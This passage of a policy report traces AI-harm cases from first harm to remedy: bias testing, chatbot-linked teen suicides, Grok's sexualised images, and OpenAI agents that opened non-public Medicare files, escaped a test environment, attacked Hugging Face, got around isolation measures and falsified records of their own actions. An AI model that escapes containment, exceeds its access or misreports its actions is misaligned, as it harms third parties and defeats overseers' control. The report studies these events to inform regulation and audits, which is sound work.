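The quality of the work varied widely. Most lenders looked for a fairer version of a biased model by retraining it with one input removed at a time. A few built thousands of alternatives and picked the fairest of those that performed nearly as well as the original. Some modellers rejected any alternative that was even slightly less accurate. Executives could overrule the fair lending team if they accepted the legal risk. One engineer said testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups.

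Some banks did not let the people who built a model see the results of its bias test, for fear that they would use customers' race in the model. The banks told them only that they had to change it. This may have been workable with simple scoring formulas, but it makes a complex model very hard to fix.

The researchers recruited people with experience of bias testing, partly through their own contacts, so the study may have missed lenders that do little testing. It also describes what companies do without measuring whether fewer borrowers suffer discrimination as a result. Its finding about examiners is still useful because, as Black and colleagues note, recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination almost never include examiners. Under the Trump administration, the federal government has been dismantling parts of the system that Black and colleagues describe.

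Enforcement of New York's chatbot laws depends on the attorney general hearing about a problem. California's audits under SB 1119 are closer to examinations, because an outsider must check the company even if nobody complains. But if companies can choose their auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

Examiners can also find weaknesses before criminals do. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers, says its cybersecurity examinations have commonly found incomplete lists of equipment and firms that did not know where they kept private data, Blank Rome reports. The firms' customers would not have known enough to complain about these problems. The department now lists new developments such as frontier AI models as a possible reason for firms to reassess their risks.

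### Early checks on the newest laws

There is much less evidence on the laws of 2025 and 2026. In 12 warning letters to nudify sites, the FTC wrote that it had "reason to believe" each site had failed to comply. But the agency presumably picked sites it already suspected, so the letters can't be used to estimate the share of all platforms that obey the law. The FTC could estimate that share by sending test requests, using images of people who had agreed to take part, to a random sample of platforms and timing the responses.

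A similar test could work for SB 243. Researchers could pose as troubled users, follow a fixed script and record how often each chatbot offered a crisis line. This would show whether each company had a working procedure, but not whether the crisis line helped anyone.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with advanced hacking abilities, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

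The dispute shows a weakness in laws that let companies write their own standards. Whether OpenAI complied depends on what one of its own documents meant. The legal duty to publish such documents has some value, because The Midas Project could not have made its accusation without it. But outsiders can't inspect the model's safeguards directly, and a company could avoid such disputes by writing a vaguer framework.

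### Free services and general-purpose models

Even full compliance does not help people whose harm falls outside the law. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 defines harm and faulty service broadly enough to cover many injuries from AI, but it excludes free services, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). Someone harmed by following a chatbot's dangerous medical advice might therefore have a claim only if they had paid for the chatbot. The exclusion makes more sense for favours between neighbours than for companies that give away chatbots to attract customers.

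Kumar and colleagues have seen no AI consumer cases in Indian courts, but this doesn't show that Indian consumers are safe. They suggest that consumers may not know their rights and that enforcement agencies may lack technical skill. A victim would also have to prove that the AI caused the injury, then work out whether to blame the company that trained the model, the one that adapted it or the one that offered the service.

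Laws that assume an AI system has one job are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that an evaluator can test a single-purpose tool against known answers, using the kind of data it will handle in practice, and another evaluator can repeat the test. None of this holds for a model that writes both children's stories and legal letters. The paper cites a New Mexico bill that would require companies to disclose the owners of their datasets and the factors behind each output. A credit-scoring company could probably do that, but the developer of a large language model could not do it in any useful way.

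New York City's hiring law has the same problem. An auditor can run thousands of old applications through a CV-screening tool and compare the results for men and women. But a manager might instead paste ten CVs into a general chatbot and ask who seems best. The next manager will word the question differently and may get different results, so an auditor who tests the first question learns little about the second.

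Wang and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate uses of AI and their effects, because they think rules aimed at models tend to rely on things that are easy to measure, such as the computing used in training, and these are often poor guides to harm. Their argument is persuasive for hiring and lending, where a regulator can reach the employer or bank. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where the developer may be the only party involved that obeys the law.

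### People who never used the AI

Most chatbot laws protect only users. S. 9051-B, for example, covers "a user of a covered AI companion", so it does not protect someone attacked by a chatbot's user. The Take It Down Act and the EU's ban on nudifier apps are exceptions. Rules for frontier developers are meant to protect everyone, but they do not compensate victims. If a developer broke SB 53 and a disaster followed, the fine would go to the state, and the victims would still have to sue under ordinary liability law.

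Europe has gone further on compensation. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, even if the company gives it away. The injured person does not have to be a customer. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the software was defective or caused the injury, provided the victim shows that this is likely. A person hurt by a hospital's faulty diagnostic AI should have a better chance of compensation in Europe than in India.

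The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A pensioner who sends her savings to a scammer using an AI-generated voice can't use the directive to recover the money. Britain's refund rule would probably cover her, but only if she paid by domestic bank transfer.

California's newest laws do little for workers who lose jobs to AI. SB 947 requires a human to be involved when an employer uses an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. That helps employees whom the system has assessed unfairly, but not those whose employers decide to replace them with cheaper software, because a human has already made that decision. For those workers, a companion law, SB 951, requires detailed notice that AI has displaced their jobs.

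## Four cases traced from first harm to remedy

A law can be in force for years without helping an injured person. That person needs somebody to notice the harm, stop it and pay for it. The table shows how many days after the first known harm each of these steps happened in four well-known AI cases. The first case involves two deaths. A dash means the step had not happened or its date is uncertain.

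| Case | Day 0 | Discovered | Disclosed | First formal official step | Main product change | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sewell Setzer III (Character.AI) | 28 February 2024 | — | 237, by lawsuit | 288, Texas investigation | 636, end of open-ended chat for under-18s | 679, agreement to settle |
| 1. Adam Raine (ChatGPT) | 11 April 2025 | — | 137, by lawsuit | 153, federal order for information | 171, parental controls | — |
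| 2. Sexualised Grok images | 29 December 2025 | 0 | 0, images posted publicly | 4, Indian order to X | 16, limits on editing pictures of real people | — |
| 3. Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | — | 84, to the government | — | — | — |
| 4. Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 5 (victim), 9 (OpenAI) | 5, by the victim | 11, bill in Congress | — | — |

For the two deaths, day 0 is the date of death, though no court has found that a chatbot caused either one.

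These four cases can't show how often AI causes such harm or how long a typical victim waits, because they leave out problems that companies quickly fixed and victims who never learned that AI was involved. But a single case can show how a warning reached someone with the power to act, and where it was held up. It can also establish a minimum delay, since a family still waiting for a final settlement after 957 days will wait at least that long in total.

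### Deaths after long conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that Character.AI failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship that led her son to withdraw from his family (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). She also alleged that the company did not notify her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026). Google has said it had no part in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

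Garcia sued before any regulator acted. Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI's treatment of children in December 2024, 51 days after she filed. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage, a judge decides whether the law would provide a remedy if the allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish what had happened.

Character.AI added some safety features when the lawsuit became public, but it didn't stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots until November 2025, 399 days after Garcia sued. No new law required this, so the company could probably have acted much sooner.

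On 7 January 2026, the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public at the time. A settlement spares a family a trial, but the court makes no finding about what caused the death, so the next family has to prove its case from the beginning.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, 957 days after Setzer's death. Its settlements with five families were still "preliminary" at that point, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The company blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and AI talent, and said it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

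In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The buyer in such a sale generally doesn't take on the company's old debts, so people who are owed money can collect only from the sale proceeds and whatever else the company has left. The company's statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid for the app at over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney offered another $20 million to license the technology.

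Together, the two cash bids would cover about five months of Character.AI's recent losses. This is the problem Shavell's model of liability describes, that a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. Garcia and the other four families may still be paid in full, because Google is also a party to at least some of the settlements. A family whose only claim was against a failed start-up would have to compete with the company's other creditors.

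The bankruptcy also gave a judge some influence over child safety. Forty state attorneys general asked him to protect young users and their chat histories, which a buyer might otherwise acquire. The winning bidder for the app will not get the accounts or data of users under 18, CNA reports. On 3 December, a consumer data watchdog and the attorneys general opposing the sales asked to delay the approval hearing by seven days (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). If the judge approves the sale, a new owner will decide how the chatbots behave, within any limits the law and the court set.

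### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave their son harmful information, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of known dangers.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron reports the company's argument that Raine broke its terms of use and had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The full chat logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either account. Even if Raine was already suicidal, a court could find that the chatbot made matters worse.

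OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days after the lawsuit, while Character.AI's ban took 399 days. The comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because parental controls are a much smaller change and help only if a parent sets them up. Thubron writes that OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed some of its restrictions on conversations about mental health a month later.

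The courts have moved more slowly. A San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated on 30 January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the Raines' case. Coordination can save years of repeated work because the plaintiffs can share evidence. But in August 2026, almost 16 months after Raine's death, another judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

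The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a summary of five wrongful-death claims. Two concern boys aged 16 and 17, and three concern adults aged 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls and most of the new duties toward minors would not have protected the adults.

A newer case raises doubts about how well the safeguards work for children. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died by suicide in April 2026, more than six months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His parents allege he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a court finds this true, OpenAI's safeguards missed at least one child in obvious danger.

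The Habibs also say that their son had no history of mental illness. If that is true, OpenAI could not repeat one argument it used against the Raines, but it would not prove that the chatbot caused his death, because many people hide their distress from their families.

Officials mostly acted after the families did. Sixteen days after the Raines sued, federal regulators ordered OpenAI to provide information. Mondaq describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general warned chatbot companies that "sycophantic and delusional" answers might break consumer protection and children's privacy laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, 551 days after Raine's death.

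Setzer, Raine and Habib all used the products their parents blame, so their families could identify a company to sue and had at least a partial record of what the chatbot had told their sons. Even so, Setzer's case took 237 days to reach a court, and Raine's took 137.

### Fake images that everyone could see

On 29 December 2025, the social network X let users edit posted pictures with one click, using the chatbot Grok. Users quickly made sexualised pictures of real women and some children, often by asking Grok to put them in revealing clothes. Some people had used Grok this way earlier in 2025, but day 0 here is the start of the mass abuse.

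This harm came to light without a lawsuit because Grok posted the images in public. Victims complained, and journalists reported on the images. By 2 January 2026, the Indian government had ordered X to fix the problem and report back, and French ministers had referred the images to prosecutors.

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | India orders X to act; French ministers alert prosecutors |
| 11 | X limits Grok's image tool on the network to paying users |
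| 12 and 13 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
| 14 | Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opens a formal investigation |
| 16 | X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing |
| 28 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

X made its first change after a week of official pressure, and a more serious one within days of the two blocks and Ofcom's announcement. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but not how much any one regulator contributed, because journalists and victims were pressing X at the same time.

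Charging for the image tool was a weak remedy. Fewer people could make such images, and those who did were easier to trace, but anyone willing to pay could continue. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, which was a much blunter remedy. They did not have to prove a breach of the law first, but the block also cut off people who used Grok harmlessly. Both countries restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards.

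Ofcom and the European Commission could act within a month because they already had laws on harmful content on social networks. Ofcom's powers covered the images that people shared on X, but Ofcom said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, because of how the law treats chatbots. The EU's ban on AI made for such images took effect in December 2026, 338 days after the one-click tool.

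Sixteen days is fast for regulation, but it was slow for the people in the pictures, because at the peak rate Booth reported, Grok would have produced about 160,000 sexualised images in one day. X could stop Grok from making more, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already saved.

Many of the victims had accounts on X, but they were harmed by what other people asked Grok to do, so no warning to users or parental control would have protected them. One victim, the writer Ashley St. Clair, sued xAI, the company that makes Grok, on day 17. Her case was much easier in one respect than those of the chatbot users' families, because anyone could see what Grok had made.

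### An agent in a government health portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later.

Those 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to tell the government. If it discovered the access on 9 September, it reported it within a day, but if it knew on 19 June, it waited 83 days. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, while a reporting deadline would shorten only the second, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

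The harm may have been small, because the "non-public" files did not necessarily contain patients' records. But neither the portal's managers nor the patients could assess the danger while they didn't know about it. They were not OpenAI's customers in this matter and had no reason to watch its agents.

The delay may have mattered more to other potential victims. The Medicare access happened 23 days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even earlier, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other login details, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

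LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that OpenAI did not tell the EU's AI regulator about RubyGems and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. Prompt reports of the two incidents might have led someone to question, before July, how OpenAI was containing its agents, but nobody knows whether a regulator would have understood the incidents' importance.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

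Hugging Face, which hosts over a million AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose the attack. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its systems and that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It suspected a leading AI developer but did not know which one.

OpenAI's agents began escaping from their test environment on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack, that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. A victim with a weaker security team than Hugging Face's might not have noticed the attack, and OpenAI might then have taken longer to trace it to its agents.

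An existing safety measure made it harder for Hugging Face to respond to the attack. Platformer writes that the Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face therefore could not use those models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones instead. The limits may also have prevented an unknown number of other attacks.

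Hugging Face was a partner of OpenAI but had not agreed to be attacked. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly thanked the OpenAI team and called the agents' autonomy "mind-blowing". OpenAI then gave his company access to its defensive tools. A victim that wants to keep working with a powerful developer may prefer such an arrangement to a lawsuit. That preference makes liability a weaker deterrent, even when the developer is rich and has admitted what happened.

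Eight states sued OpenAI in October, 95 days after the break-in, and cited it alongside their claims about children. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### Did OpenAI have to tell Europe?

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Whether the law required this is much less clear.

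The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", which it defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI argues that only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face case. But "property" in this definition appears to mean physical objects. The agents damaged none, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

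LawAI finds a broader reading more convincing. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI products with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed also include serious cybersecurity breaches, though neither document binds a court. The guidelines mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment, which implies that the AI can be the attacker as well as the target.

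Even the broader reading may not cover a model that is not on sale in the EU. The main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the attack. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the most natural reason for the duty to apply. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for saying nothing.

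This is an odd basis for a reporting duty, because the danger to Hugging Face did not depend on whether Europeans could buy one of the models. LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by models count and to clarify whether near misses do. It also wants California lawmakers to require reports whenever a model escapes its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack, even if no one is hurt. Developers can recognise those events more easily than they can judge whether the risk of catastrophe has "materially" increased, which is the current state law's test for one category of incident.

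If developers had to report every trivial test failure, officials could miss the serious ones. But the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both reached organisations outside OpenAI, so a rule limited to such incidents would have covered them without requiring a report each time an agent misbehaved in a laboratory.

### Klonick's objection

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) accepts that the break-in was serious but thinks the alarm about it encourages the wrong laws. In her view, OpenAI, which hoped to sell shares to the public soon, described an ordinary failure of control as evidence that its models were extraordinarily capable. She does not claim that the company staged the attack.

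The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick objects that a kill switch addresses the fear of an overpowerful machine, whereas the problem at OpenAI was that the company had lowered its safeguards and built a poor test environment. She prefers independent audits of test environments, mandatory incident reports, security standards for testing, and clear liability to third parties. She also warns that a bad rule can be very hard to replace, as with Europe's cookie notices.

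Platformer rejects a cruder version of this argument, that the attack was a marketing stunt, because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and had to deal with law enforcement. Platformer grants that OpenAI might gain something by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that this would outweigh the damage. Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

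Klonick is right that the alarm can benefit the company that caused it. But her claim that someone simply "left the door open" predates the detailed investigations of August and doesn't fit their findings. According to LawAI, about 1,200 agents were involved, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They got around measures meant to keep them apart, and some falsified the records of their own actions. The company's carelessness and the agents' unusual capability could both have contributed to the attack.

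Her practical point is stronger than her account of what went wrong. A kill switch would have helped only after someone noticed the attack and identified its source, and OpenAI did not know for nine days that its agents had attacked anyone. The bill's reporting duty, which Klonick also supports in principle, would apply even later. An auditor who tested the containment before OpenAI started the agents could have acted while Hugging Face was still safe.
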